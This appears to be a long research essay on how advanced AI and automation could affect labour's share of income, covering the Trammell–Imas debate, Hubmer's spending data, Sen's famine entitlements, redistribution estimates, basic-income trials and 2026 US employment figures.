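One assumption is that the economy makes a single product, "output", which people can either consume or turn into new machines at a fixed rate. Labour can then keep a large share of income only if output in general needs human work, including the output that becomes machines. That is hard to believe once robots can build robots, since few concert-goers care whether people or robots built the factory that made the loudspeakers. Trammell suggests treating consumption and machine-building separately, so that human work can be essential to consumption without being essential to machine-building. Machines can then multiply quickly and become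 very cheap relative to concerts. Oddly, if building machines did need people, machines would multiply more slowly and labour's share would take longer to rise.

The other simplification is that people divide their budgets the same way however rich they are. Economists often assume this because it makes many people's demand much easier to add up, but it rules out luxuries.

Ray and Mookherjee (2021), in *Growth, automation, and the long-run share of labor*, prove that labour's share of income goes to zero if machines can do every task, robots can multiply without human help, people can't keep improving at one job without limit, and some households save patiently enough. The result also depends on demand not shifting towards the sectors where people have an advantage. Wages can still rise for ever in their model, because the economy grows faster than labour's share shrinks.

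### Other things could stay scarce too

Labour's share approaches 100 per cent in Trammell's formula because human work is the only thing in it that machines can't multiply. In reality there are others, such as natural beaches, historical artefacts and clear flight paths for private jets. If we add one good that is as scarce and desirable as human work, labour's share approaches 50 per cent. With nine such goods, it approaches 10 per cent. Mining alone already makes up 1.2 per cent of American GDP. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1 per cent, and wages in that sector come to less than 0.6 per cent of GDP.

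Some things keep their total value even when machines make huge quantities of them, because buyers want more than their rivals have. Suppose two companies are fighting a lawsuit, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of the total legal effort. If both double their effort, their chances stay the same and an extra hour of legal work is worth half as much. So total spending on the case stays the same, however cheap AI lawyers become.

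Real lawsuits might be different. Trammell suggests that, after a certain point, the evidence might decide the case whatever else the lawyers did, and spending would then fall. In war, by contrast, if the larger force nearly always wins, an extra drone may be worth as much when each side has a million as when each had a thousand. Spending on drones would then grow with their number. If machines made the drones, labour's share could fall towards zero.

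People may also have insatiable wants. Trammell's example is a utilitarian who wants to create as many happy artificial minds as possible. If everyone were like this, and a unit of machine output could always provide at least 0.01 units of satisfaction by creating such minds, labour's share would rise to about 84 per cent as people tired of other machine-made goods. It would then fall to 27 per cent at *K* = 100 and 3.5 per cent at *K* = 1,000. An endless desire for more years of life could have the same effect, if machines could supply them.

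### The time that human services take

Someone who spends the evening at a concert can't spend it on whatever entertainment the machines have come up with. To include this cost, Trammell lets *L* be the fraction of people's time that they spend on human-intrinsic goods, and changes the formula to

*u* = (1 − *L*) × *N*(1 − *e*^(−*K*)) + *L*.

Here *N* is the quality of what machines offer. Time with a person is always worth 1, and time with machine-made goods is worth *N*(1 − *e*^(−*K*)). Once time with machine-made goods is worth more than 1, people lose by spending any of their time with a person instead, so they want none of it even if it is free.

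For example, if *N* is 2, time with machine-made goods is worth 0.79 at *K* = 0.5, and people prefer to spend all their time with each other. At *K* = 1 it is worth 1.26, and spending on human work drops to zero. Trammell compares this to a rich passenger who prefers Waymo's driverless cars and wouldn't take an Uber even if it were free, just as most people wouldn't go back to riding a slow, bumpy horse. Appetite and room in the house are limited, like time, so someone who eats a dinner cooked by a person has no appetite left for a better one cooked by a machine.

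The sudden drop to zero comes from assuming that every hour with a person is worth the same. If the first hour each week were worth far more than the tenth, people might keep the first and give up the rest. The argument is also weaker for care than for entertainment. Washing a patient may take the same twenty minutes whether a nurse or a robot does it, so choosing the nurse takes no extra time. The argument would apply more strongly to tutoring if a machine could teach algebra in half the time.

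### Coca-Cola and the singers of Mongolia

Labour's share approaches 100 per cent in the first formula because people tire of machine-made goods. But people mostly tire of getting more of the same goods, and inventors keep creating new ones.

Trammell illustrates this with soft drinks. If 7Up and Coke were the only soft drinks, and the supply of 7Up kept growing while the supply of Coke stayed fixed, most spending on soft drinks would eventually go to Coke. The Coca-Cola Company is in an even better position, since it can choose how much Coke to sell. Yet original Coke's share of American soda sales has fallen from over 50 per cent in 1940 to under 20 per cent today, because other companies developed hundreds of different drinks instead of just making more 7Up.

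He then imagines economists in Mongolia in the year 1000. They might have predicted that song would eventually take nearly all spending, since people would have enough horses, cheese and yurts, while a song would always need a singer. A thousand years later, song's share is still close to zero, because people invented new goods such as cars and smartphones, which no number of horses could replace.

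To include new goods, Trammell lets the ceiling on machine-made goods, now called *N*, rise over time:

*u* = *N*(1 − *e*^(−*K*/*N*)) + (1 − *e*^(−*L*)).

With *L* fixed at 1 again, labour's share depends on whether the ceiling keeps up with the quantity of goods.

| Machine-made goods, *K* | Ceiling, *N* | Labour's share of spending |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10 | 9% |
| 100 | 10 | 99% |
| 100 | 30 | 9% |
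| 100 | 100 | 1% |

If machine output grows tenfold and nobody invents anything, labour receives nearly all income. If inventors also triple the ceiling, labour's share stays about the same, and if they raise it tenfold, labour's share falls to almost nothing. Trammell expects the ceiling to rise fast enough to reduce labour's share, since advanced AI would be doing the inventing.

Computing shows that a good's share of spending can fall or rise. In the podcast *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, the host Dwarkesh Patel notes that the number of transistors has grown at least a trillionfold while the share of the economy spent on computing has been decreasing. For most of that time, computing got cheaper faster than people found new uses for it. But Patel says that an H100, a chip used for AI, now costs more to rent than it did three years ago, even though better chips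 are available. Better AI models have made the same chip more useful.

The Mongolian example is less worrying for workers in general than for singers. Most of the goods that replaced horses and yurts also needed human labour, so new inventions created work even as they drew spending away from singers. Struck and Velic (2019), in *Automation, New Technology and Non-Homothetic Preferences*, give roughly this explanation for why labour has kept its share of income. They argue that demand moves to more sophisticated goods as machines take over older tasks. This shift would no longer help workers if machines could make the sophisticated goods too.

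Trammell accepts that human-intrinsic goods might be special. He can imagine that even a quintillion dollars of research wouldn't produce entertainment that people preferred to watching the footballer Lionel Messi or the chess player Magnus Carlsen. But he thinks most products with a loyal following are more like Coke.

### Status through investment

Rich people who compete for status can bid up the price of human work, but they can also compete by owning things. Trammell's examples are sports teams, racehorses and the rocket companies that Musk and Bezos founded. Some people may just want to top the list of the world's richest. If machines can build machines without human help, none of the money spent on this competition need go to workers.

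Over time, people who prefer investing to spending end up with more of the money. Suppose two people start equally rich. One's fortune grows by 10 per cent a year, and the other's grows by 2 per cent because the owner spends more on chefs and musicians. After fifty years, the first has 98 per cent of their combined wealth, so their total spending mostly reflects the first person's tastes.

On Patel's podcast, Imas replied that great industrialists in the past went on to build libraries, and that people would have less reason to invest once they had enough of what machines could make. Trammell answered that heirs and foundations used to break up large fortunes, and that this might happen less if the owners lived much longer. Imas conceded that if wealth became concentrated enough, a few unusual people might decide the outcome.

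### What happened to labour's share in the United States

*The Race Between Preferences and Technology* (Hubmer, 2018) tests whether a growing demand for human labour can keep up with technology. Joachim Hubmer, whose research on rich households Imas cites, used official tables of what around four hundred industries buy from one another to calculate how much of each product's price pays for labour, including the labour that went into its inputs. He then matched the results to surveys of household spending from 1980 to 2015.

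Richer households spent a larger share of their money on the labour that went into what they bought. That share was 6 to 8 percentage points higher for a household at the 90th percentile of income than for one at the 10th. By making households richer, economic growth should therefore have raised labour's share of income, but labour's share was roughly stable until about 1980 and then fell.

Hubmer's explanation is that the price of equipment and software fell by 6.3 per cent a year relative to consumer goods between 1982 and 2007. He estimates an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of about 1.35. Because this is above 1, firms spend a larger share of their money on capital when it gets cheaper. The table splits the change in labour's share, in percentage points, into the effects he estimates. The totals differ slightly because of rounding.

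| Cause | 1950–1982 | 1982–2007 | Whole period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firms replacing labour with capital | −3.6 | −8.0 | −11.6 |
| Richer buyers choosing more labour-intensive goods | +4.2 | +3.5 | +7.7 |
| Buyers switching to goods that became cheaper | −0.1 | −1.0 | −1.1 |
| Total in the model | +0.4 | −5.5 | −5.0 |
| Actual change | +0.2 | −6.8 | −6.6 |

Rising incomes helped labour by about the same amount each year in both periods, roughly 0.14 points. What changed was technology, whose effect nearly tripled from 0.11 points a year to 0.32. The published version, Hubmer's *The Race Between Preferences and Technology* (2023), reaches the same overall conclusion. (Some economists doubt that labour's share fell at all. Imas mentions research that attributes the apparent fall to changes in accounting.)

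Rising incomes have also helped some workers more than others. *The Income Channel to Labor-Market Polarization* finds that as people get richer, they shift their spending towards sectors that employ many high- and low-skilled workers. It estimates that changes in household incomes explain 42 per cent of the rise in high-skilled workers' relative wages between 1980 and 2016.

The finding about rich households is fairly robust. According to Hubmer's *Supplement to “The Race Between Preferences and Technology”* (2023), it holds after adjusting for imports and firms' profit margins, and it doesn't depend on any single sector. However, it almost disappears when products are sorted only into manufacturing and services, because labour's share is similar in both. This is a problem for Imas's argument, which relies heavily on Comin and colleagues' evidence that richer societies move from manufactured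 goods towards services, since that shift isn't necessarily towards human work.

Hubmer's data also don't show why rich households buy labour-intensive things. Embodied labour includes the work of a furniture factory's accountant as well as a nanny's, and people don't buy sofas because a human did the factory's accounts. Most of the fall in labour's share came from firms using more capital to make products in the same categories. A string quartet can't replace its players with machines without losing what its audience pays for. The study is therefore good evidence that technology can outweigh the effect of rising incomes, but it doesn't show that this will happen with human-intrinsic goods.

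### The exchange between Imas and Trammell

In a reply to Trammell at the end of his essay on the relational sector, Imas says the two of them are asking different questions. Trammell wants to know what happens to labour's share in the very long run, while Imas wants to know where spending and jobs go as AI makes commodities cheap. Imas accepts that labour's share may fall, but expects it to remain substantial.

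Trammell replied in the comments that his own question was then the relevant one for labour's share. AI will make existing goods cheaper and people richer, which both help Imas's case, but it will also speed up the invention of new goods. The formal model accompanying Imas's essay omits this third effect. Trammell wrote that people have become hundreds of times richer since the Dark Ages and still spend almost nothing on human performers.

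Imas replied that performers are the wrong group to look at. His relational sector also includes care, teaching and hospitality, and he expects the human part of those jobs to become their main selling point once machines do the rest. Trammell partly accepted this. He wrote that if medicine and coffee shops count as partly relational, the relational share of spending may have risen a lot and could keep rising.

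Machine-made shirts and chairs put many artisans out of business. Imas argues that this happened because most households were too poor to care who made their things, not because people are indifferent to human work. A factory shirt kept them just as warm for a fraction of the price. Once such things cost almost nothing, people may spend the savings on human work. But most people in rich countries can already afford plenty of factory shirts, and few of them use the savings to hire a tailor.

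Imas and Trammell disagree most sharply about today's rich. Imas points out that billionaires buy handmade clothes, hand-prepared food and art by particular people, and suggests that others will do the same as they get richer. Trammell objects that the rich buy these things only because nobody has yet invented the machine-made goods they would like better. He compares Imas's reasoning to predicting how an American would spend $40,000 in 2026 by looking at someone with 40 times the average income in medieval England.

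Imas thinks the comparison fails because a medieval lord couldn't choose between handmade goods and high-quality automated ones. Today's billionaires can buy almost anything that machines make, and they still spend a lot on human work. Trammell replies that they can't buy what machines will make in fifty years, and his prediction depends on those goods.

Trammell's argument is stronger on this point. Hubmer found that, among households with the same real income, the share of spending that went to labour declined over the decades. If someone in the 1980s had assumed that poorer households would spend like the rich once their incomes caught up, they would have overestimated how much of that spending would go to labour. But the decline came mainly from changes in how firms made things, so Imas could still be right about goods that people want a person to provide.

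### Facts, time spans and quantities

Imas eventually agreed that he had overstated the difference between their questions. They still disagree partly because they have different quantities in mind. If labour's share fell from 60 to 20 per cent and most of that 20 per cent went to teachers and carers, Imas could reasonably call the remaining share substantial. Trammell would still see a large fall, though not to the near-zero share he expects in the end. He thinks a stable share of less than 5 per cent would lead to much the same inequality as zero. He also warns that a few star entertainers could keep labour's total share up while everybody else's shrank.

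Imas and Trammell disagree partly about timing. In the example with the artificial minds, labour's share rises to 84 per cent before it falls to almost nothing, so Imas could be right for decades even if Trammell is right in the end. Trammell expects the taste for human work to slow the fall in labour's share.

The rest is factual, and some of it can be checked now. Imas suggests asking people what they would pay for a doctor's appointment in which machines do everything, and what they would pay for one in which a person still delivers the diagnosis. Similar surveys could cover teaching and hospitality, and would give a much better idea of the relational sector's size.

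How quickly new machine-made goods will draw spending away from human work is harder to find out. As Patel notes, nobody can measure the demand for a drug that doesn't exist yet. Researchers could partly test this on past data by following households with the same real income over several decades to see whether they spent less and less on things they wanted a person to provide. Hubmer's data come close to what this test needs, but researchers would first have to separate work that households want a person to do, such as a nanny's, from other labour that goes into what they buy, such as that of an accountant at a furniture factory.

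## Who receives the surplus, and how that changes the demand for work

Tastes affect what gets made only when somebody can pay. A parent with no income may want a human tutor for their children as much as a billionaire does, but no tutor will be hired as a result. Economists call wants backed by the ability to pay "effective demand". The case for lasting labour demand therefore depends on people having both endless wants and purchasing power, which means they must receive some of the surplus.

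### Famines without a shortage of food

In 1822 Ricardo drafted a speech for Parliament arguing that Ireland could have "a glut of corn, and a starving people". Another member had seen a contradiction between reports of starving people and reports of farmers with too much to sell. Ricardo argued that Irish wages were just enough to live on potatoes, so when the potato crop failed, labourers couldn't afford grain, however much of it there was.

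In *Food, Economics and Entitlements*, a 1985 lecture, the economist Amartya Sen uses the speech to distinguish between whether food exists and whether people can get it. Sen defines a person's entitlements as all the combinations of goods that the person can legally get by using, selling or exchanging what they have. If none of those combinations includes enough food, the person starves.

Suppose a fisherman catches five kilos of fish a day and swaps them for ten kilos of rice, enough to feed a family. If the price of fish falls by three quarters relative to rice, the same catch buys only two and a half kilos of rice. The country has as much fish and rice as before, but the family goes hungry. A labourer who has only work to sell goes hungry in the same way after losing a job.

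Bengal in 1943, Ethiopia in 1973 and Bangladesh in 1974 all had famines, though Sen found no significant fall in food per head in any of them. He calls Bengal's a "boom famine". War spending raised incomes in and around Calcutta, and the city's buyers outbid rural labourers whose pay had not kept up. An AI boom that enriched some people and bypassed others could similarly raise the price of anything scarce, such as land.

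Bengal is a disputed example. Ó Gráda (2010) argues in *'Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency'* that the province was short of rice. Even a normal crop provided only about a pound a day for each adult man or equivalent. When officials searched the districts for hoards in 1943, they found roughly 300,000 tons of stocks and almost no surplus. Ó Gráda mainly blames the British war cabinet, which refused to divert ships to bring grain. But he thinks Bengal could have managed the shortfall in peacetime, and finds that the districts with the worst harvests did not have systematically more deaths.

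So Bengal is weaker evidence than Sen claimed, but his distinction doesn't depend on it. Food left the Ethiopian province of Wollo during the 1973 famine, and Ireland in the 1840s, because buyers elsewhere could pay for it and the hungry couldn't. Sen suggests that giving the hungry cash quickly enough might have kept some of the food there.

### Two towns with the same machines

The same reasoning applies to human services. Imagine two towns, each with 100 people and machines that bring in $10 million a year. Residents of both towns have the same tastes, but in one town two people own all the machines, while in the other everyone owns an equal share.

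Everyone in both towns spends the first $40,000 of their income on machine-made goods. They spend a fifth of each dollar above that on human services, such as lessons, care and live music, which cost $25 an hour. Nobody wants more than 10,000 hours of service a year, the work of five full-time staff. They spend the rest of their money on machine-made goods or new machines. People without shares divide the available work equally.

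| | Two owners | Everybody owns a share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income from machines | $5 million for each owner | $100,000 each |
| Human services bought in a year | 20,000 hours | 60,000 hours |
| Equivalent in full-time jobs | 10 | 30 |
| People who can afford any | 2 | 100 |
| Average earnings from this work | $5,100 for each non-owner | $15,000, on top of the $100,000 |

The second town buys three times as much human work from the same machine income. It also spreads that work more widely, because in the first town every music lesson and every hour of nursing goes to two households. The first town's wages would probably fall below $25, since 98 people would be competing for ten jobs' worth of work. Lower pay wouldn't create more jobs, because the owners already have all the staff they want.

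Sharing the surplus does not always create more work, though. If the owners had no limit on how much service they wanted, they would buy about 79,000 hours, or 40 full-time jobs, which is more than the second town buys. This is because each person spends their first $40,000 on machine-made goods before hiring anyone. The 100 people in the second town spend $4 million this way, while the two owners spend only $80,000.

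Hubmer found that richer households devote a larger share of their spending to labour, which is some evidence for this less comfortable result. But rich households also save more of their income. Whether concentrating the surplus raises or lowers demand for human work therefore depends on how soon the rich have enough staff and how much of their money they invest in machines instead.

### When the owners have enough and the workers have nothing

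In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas imagines a more extreme version of the unequal town, an island where 100 workers and ten owners live on fish and coconuts. When self-operating nets take over the fishing, the workers move to the coconut groves, and cheaper fish may leave them better off. Once a machine harvests the coconuts too, the workers earn nothing and buy nothing. Each owner wants ten fish and ten coconuts a day, so the island produces only 200 items a day, although its machines could produce 10,000.

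The argument is much older than AI, but Imas works out what it would take for it to be true of a whole economy. In the simplest version of the model,

output = baseline spending ÷ (1 − *m*).

Baseline spending is what households spend whatever their current income, and *m* is how much of each extra dollar they spend. One person's spending is another's income, so when *m* is higher, more of each extra dollar is spent again by the people who receive it. Imas assumes that workers spend 90 cents of an extra dollar and owners spend 20 cents.

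| | Before AGI | After AGI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labour share | 60% | 5% |
| Spending from an extra dollar, *m* | 62 cents | 23.5 cents |
| Baseline spending | 38 | 40 |
| Output | 100 | 52 |

In this example, prices fall by 30 per cent, but baseline spending hardly rises because people soon have enough of everything. Output nearly halves, even though the economy could produce far more than before.

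The result is very sensitive to how much baseline spending rises. If baseline spending doubled, output would stay at about 100. If it rose by half, the labour share could fall to about a third before output shrank. But if it rose only from 38 to 40, as in the table, even a modest fall in the labour share, to below 57 per cent, would shrink output.

The simple version also leaves out investment. Owners who don't spend their money might use it to build more machines, and building machines counts as output. Imas finds that investment would have to rise from 15 per cent of output to more than 50 per cent to keep output at 100. If interest rates can't fall far enough to encourage that much investment, owners try to save more than firms want to invest, and output falls until saving and investment match.

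Imas expects weak demand to slow growth, but he thinks the economy would probably not shrink. For it to shrink, the owners would have to stop wanting new things, firms would have to see nothing worth investing in, and governments would have to do nothing while most people lost their income. Patel added on his podcast that it would be very odd for investors to stop building data centres just as data centres became able to do everything.

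That argument is fairly convincing about output but much less reassuring about workers. If robots build the data centres, investment can keep the economy growing without any of the money going to the people who used to pick coconuts.

### Many sellers and few buyers

In his later essay on the relational sector, Imas argues that owners' money might reach workers because the taste for exclusive things, which he and Madarász tested, is slow to run out. An owner who has all the coconuts he can eat may still want the best cook on the island. He will have to outbid nine others, and the cook can then buy coconuts with the money. Imas calls this a "release valve", though he accepts that limits such as people's time still apply.

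But the best cook is exclusive because there is only one. The ten owners would have to hire ten people each to employ all 100 workers. If each owner wanted only five, half the workers would have no employer, and competition from them would keep down the pay of the rest. Even if everyone had a job, most people would live by selling services to a few households and could rarely afford such services themselves, which is close to Meade's future of butlers and kitchen maids.

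Imas's evidence about spending comes from a country where many people have money. As one reader commented under Imas's essay, the argument assumes that productivity gains will reach the population. If they do, nurses and music teachers can hire each other, and demand for human work doesn't depend on what a few rich people want to buy.

Countries face the problem too. Bangladesh earns about four fifths of its export income from clothes, and it uses that income to import fuel and machinery. If robots in rich countries made clothes more cheaply, Bangladesh could lose much of its purchasing power even though its garment workers were as skilled as before. They would still want goods from rich countries, and they could still cook and care for each other, but that work wouldn't earn the foreign money needed to buy those goods.

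Imas limits his optimism to rich countries because a government can tax owners who live under its laws, but Bangladesh can't tax shareholders in California. On Patel's podcast, Trammell suggests that poorer countries should start buying shares in the world's companies now, through a national fund or by subsidising their citizens' purchases. If AI makes capital very productive, small savings could grow enough to fund a great deal of consumption, but poor countries have little to save. Imas also raises the possibility that cheap, openly available AI would let them skip a stage of development, as Nigerians did when they took up mobile banking faster than Germans.

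### How much redistribution would take

Tabarrok estimates how much a government would have to transfer to workers for AI not to leave them worse off as a group. Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026) compares each scenario with a future without AI, in which GDP per person grows by 2 per cent a year and labour receives 60 per cent of it. If AI makes GDP *G* times as large as it would otherwise have been, and the labour share is *s*, then

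transfer needed, as a share of GDP = 0.60/*G* − *s*.

A negative answer means that workers come out ahead without any transfer. The results after ten years are:

| Scenario | Growth per year | Labour share | Transfer needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI does little | 2.1% | 56.6% | 2.7% of GDP |
| AI creates new tasks for people | 4.1% | 51.4% | None |
| AI displaces most labour | 10% | 22.9% | 5.3% of GDP |

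In the last row, labour's share falls by more than half, yet the transfer is still only about a twentieth of GDP. As in the imaginary economy of ten workers, fast growth makes up for most of the lost share, because GDP ends up more than twice as large as it would have been. With the last scenario's labour share but the first scenario's growth, the transfer would be about 37 per cent of GDP.

Full compensation, in Tabarrok's sense, is also a modest target, because it can be met without giving workers any of the gain. In the last scenario, the transfer gives workers exactly what they would have had without AI, while owners get almost four times what they would have had.

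A total also doesn't show which workers need the money. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, discusses an extreme scenario from Korinek and colleagues in which restoring the pay of cognitive occupations alone would take about 9 per cent of GDP. He thinks that figure makes the problem look too hard, partly because accountants retire and young people can train as nurses instead. He also points out that governments have found large sums before. American unemployment benefits reached about 2.5 per cent of GDP in 2020, and Britain once spent roughly 5 per cent of GDP compensating slave owners.

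Tabarrok would partly compensate workers by cutting taxes on work and raising taxes on consumption, which owners pay too. Federal payroll taxes raise about 6 per cent of American GDP today, but the same rates would raise only about 2.3 per cent if labour's share fell from 60 to 22.9 per cent. Replacing them with consumption taxes would then leave workers better off by about 1.8 per cent of GDP, a third of the 5.3 per cent they would need. People with no job would gain nothing from a tax cut on wages, and Tabarrok accepts that they would need payments.

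Korinek and Lockwood (2026) see this as a general problem for public finance. Rich countries raise most of their revenue by taxing labour income, so their tax base could shrink just when they most need to redistribute.

### Cheques, shares and compute

A government that has raised the money can hand it out in several ways. A universal basic income pays everybody the same amount. A negative income tax pays people less as they earn more. For example, it might guarantee $20,000 and withdraw 50 cents for each dollar earned, so someone earning $10,000 would receive $15,000 from the government. On Patel's podcast, Imas says a negative income tax would give people a minimum income from the day it became law.

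He worries more about who would control the payments. Today, people can sell their labour whoever is in government. If they lived on a government cheque instead, the next government could cut it, and they would have no wages to fall back on.

Owning shares might be safer, since shareholders have property rights and don't need an annual vote to receive a dividend. Imas favours a national fund that invests for all citizens, as Alaska's Permanent Fund has long done with oil money. He would bar people from selling their stakes, because some would sell in an emergency or fall for a scam and be left with neither wages nor capital.

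The invented economy that illustrated Restrepo's model shows how much ownership could matter. With 4,000 units of compute, its 100 workers earned 2 each, while the owners of the compute earned 2,000 in total. If every worker owned 40 units, each would receive 20 from compute as well as 2 in wages. Few people would then have reason to object to the labour share, though it would still be 9 per cent.

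Shares take time to pay off, and somebody has to choose which ones to buy. A fund that bet on today's leading AI company could miss the robotics firm that overtook it. Trammell thinks buying a stake in the whole market is still fairly easy, since private companies make up well under 20 per cent of the value of American companies, excluding tiny ones. He would have the government buy the shares with money from a broad tax, for instance on consumption, instead of seizing part of whichever company was famous at the time. Without strong redistribution of some kind, Trammell and Patel (2025) expect full automation to make inequality grow indefinitely.

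### Bargaining power

Workers could also get more of the surplus through their pay. The Economic Policy Institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, a 2024 report by Josh Bivens and Ben Zipperer, argues that American wages have grown slowly because employers hold too much power, and that technology has had little to do with it. Changing jobs is hard because it can mean a new commute, new childcare and a new health insurer. An employer can therefore pay somewhat less than a worker is worth without losing the worker. Unions, minimum wages and low unemployment all help raise pay.

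The Economic Policy Institute's best example is the late 1990s, when the internet was spreading and productivity growth had sped up, yet ordinary workers' wages grew at a healthy rate because low unemployment made employers compete for staff. The institute would therefore focus political effort on unions and full employment before AI-specific labour policies.

That makes sense while employers need people. Suppose a worker produces $50 of value an hour and earns $20, and a machine could do the same work for $45. A union could push the wage up to nearly $45. If the machine's cost falls to $15, the union can't protect even the $20 wage unless the law requires a person or customers insist on one. Bargaining power affects how far below the machine's cost pay settles, but it doesn't raise that cost. The Economic Policy Institute (2026) more or less accepts this. In a May 2026 webinar, its answer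 to what should happen if AI did devalue labour was "Ownership has to be redistributed".

### Whether people would still take the jobs

All these schemes affect the supply of labour as well as the demand for it. People with a guaranteed income could turn down jobs that employers still offer, as in Bezos's forecast of a labour shortage.

The best recent American evidence comes from an experiment by OpenResearch, a non-profit that Altman helped fund. Eva Vivalt, Elizabeth Rhodes and colleagues reported the employment results in 2024. They recruited 3,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois, aged 21 to 40, and chose 1,000 of them at random to receive $1,000 a month for three years. The other 2,000 received $50 a month. Nobody had to work, or look for work, to keep the money.

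People who received $1,000 a month worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group and were 2 percentage points less likely to be in the labour force. Their partners cut their hours by a similar amount. Recipients' own income, not counting the payments, was about $1,500 a year lower, or 13 cents for each extra dollar they received. They spent most of the freed time on leisure, and there was no sign that they used the money to hold out for better jobs.

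So cash does reduce work, but most people kept working. This is strong evidence about paying people $1,000 a month for three years, but much weaker evidence about abundance. Few people can live on $12,000 a year, and anyone who gave up a good job would have needed another when the payments stopped.

Lottery prizes are a better guide to the effects of larger and more lasting sums. Golosov, Graber, Mogstad and Novgorodsky studied the tax records of American winners and found that each extra $100 of wealth cut a household's earnings by about $2.30 a year. At that rate, a $1 million prize would cut earnings by about $23,000 a year, a large part of many households' pay. However, winners who stop working can still rely on shops being staffed, because everybody else still has to work.

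Alaska's dividend goes to nearly everyone in the state, usually between $1,000 and $2,000 a year. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states with similar trends before the payments began in 1982. They found no fall in overall employment, although part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. They suggest that Alaskans spent the money locally, which created jobs and offset any wish to work less. A trial that pays a few people scattered across a city can't detect this effect, because their spending is too small a share of any business's sales.

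If a generous guaranteed income did lead many people to quit, the result would depend on whether machines could replace them. A warehouse whose packers wanted $40 an hour would buy robots that cost $25 an hour, so the income would speed up automation. A family that wanted a human piano teacher would have to pay $40 an hour or do without one.

In the town where everybody owns a share of the machines, buyers want 60,000 hours of human service a year, or about twelve hours a week from each resident. But people who already receive $100,000 might not want to work for $25 an hour. If half of them chose to stay at home, the others would have to work about 24 hours a week to meet the same demand, and could ask for much higher wages. Employers would have trouble finding staff even though nobody in the town needed a job to live on.

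## What employment data and economists' forecasts show

Employers may stop adding jobs because they need fewer workers or because they can't find more. The latest American figures give some support to both explanations. According to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026), economists had expected employers to add 90,000 jobs that month. The unemployment rate still fell to 4.0 per cent because people left the labour force. Rainey reports that the labour force has shrunk by 1 million in a year.

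One month's job figures are too noisy to support firm conclusions. The Bureau of Labor Statistics treats a monthly change as statistically significant only if it is at least about 122,000 jobs, and both the November loss and its difference from the forecast were smaller than that. Revisions can also be large. Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026) shows that September's gain was revised from 60,000 jobs to 3,000.

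Carl Weinberg, an economist quoted by Rainey, called the November report "awesomely strong", arguing that employers can't add many jobs when nearly everybody who wants to work is already employed. But a shortage of workers should push up pay, and average hourly pay rose by only 3.0 per cent over the year, to $38.10. Prices rose by 3.7 per cent, so an hour's pay bought about 0.7 per cent less than a year earlier.

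The change in the labour share is much clearer. Workers received 63.9 per cent of the value that non-farm businesses added in early 2000 (Crosby, *A new low for American workers*, 2026), but 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). A broader Commerce Department measure, which divides pay and benefits by the income of the whole economy, was 49.6 per cent in the third quarter. According to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), 2026 could be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

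The business measure of the labour share probably fell again in the third quarter. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports that labour costs per unit of output fell at an annual rate of 0.7 per cent. The labour share is the labour cost of a unit divided by its price, so it falls whenever prices rise faster than unit labour costs.

Private employers' total wage bill still grew by 4.5 per cent in the year to October 2026, or roughly 0.7 per cent after inflation, because people worked more hours in total. The American economy may therefore be in the situation Albrecht describes in Economic Forces, where labour's share of income falls while total demand for labour rises. Hubmer dates the start of the fall in labour's share to about 1980, so AI can't have started it.

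### Missing white-collar jobs

If AI is already replacing people, the effect should appear first in office work, because language models can't do manual labour. Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) describes a November report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers think the gap comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and they name AI as a possible cause.

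A gap like this doesn't necessarily raise the unemployment rate. Someone who would have become a junior analyst but works in a café instead counts as employed, and someone who stays at university instead of looking for work isn't counted in the labour force.

The 1.5 million figure depends on how well the old trend predicts what would have happened without AI. Firms hired heavily after the pandemic and then faced higher interest rates, so white-collar hiring might have slowed anyway. The timing also doesn't fit AI very well, because in April 2023 ChatGPT was less than five months old and few employers had reorganised office work around it.

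The evidence on young workers is somewhat better, because researchers can compare them with older people in the same occupations. In *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor*, Chandar mentions research with Erik Brynjolfsson and Ruyu Chen that found slower entry-level hiring in jobs exposed to AI. The first version of that research, from 2025, used payroll records and found a 13 per cent relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) still summarised the American evidence similarly, reporting weaker employment growth for entry-level workers in those occupations.

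Official unemployment figures could easily fail to show this. The unemployment rate for graduates was only 2.6 per cent in October, but it covers people aged 25 and over, so it leaves out most new graduates.

### Albrecht's comparison of industries

Albrecht concludes that software hasn't driven out human labour in industries that have used computers heavily for decades. He sorts American industries by how much software they buy relative to the value they add. Labour's share is 67 per cent in the most software-intensive industries and 55 per cent in the least.

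The comparison doesn't show that software left labour's share intact, because it looks across industries instead of following each one as it bought more software. A consulting firm buys a lot of software because many of its staff work at desks, and it owns little else. A pipeline company needs few workers, and most of its income goes to the pipeline's owners. The consulting firm would probably have the higher labour share even without software. Hubmer did follow the economy over time, and he estimates that most of the fall in labour's share after 1982 came from firms replacing workers with cheaper equipment and software.

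Buying software is also different from automating a job, since much software needs someone to operate it. Even where software replaces people, partial automation can leave labour's share very high. Suppose an engineering firm pays its staff $50 for the calculations in each design and $50 for the judgement. If software then does the calculations for $1 and the firm still pays $50 for the judgement, labour receives $50 of the $51 spent, or about 98%.

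| Who does the work | Cost of a design | Pay per design | Labour's share of the cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People do everything | $100 | $100 | 100% |
| Software calculates, people judge | $51 | $50 | 98% |
| Software does both, at $1 each | $2 | $0 | 0% |

In the second row, the firm has automated half its work and labour's share has hardly changed. Someone with data from only the first two rows might conclude that software was no threat to labour's share. (Even so, pay per design has halved, so the staff earn as much as before only if customers order twice as many designs.)

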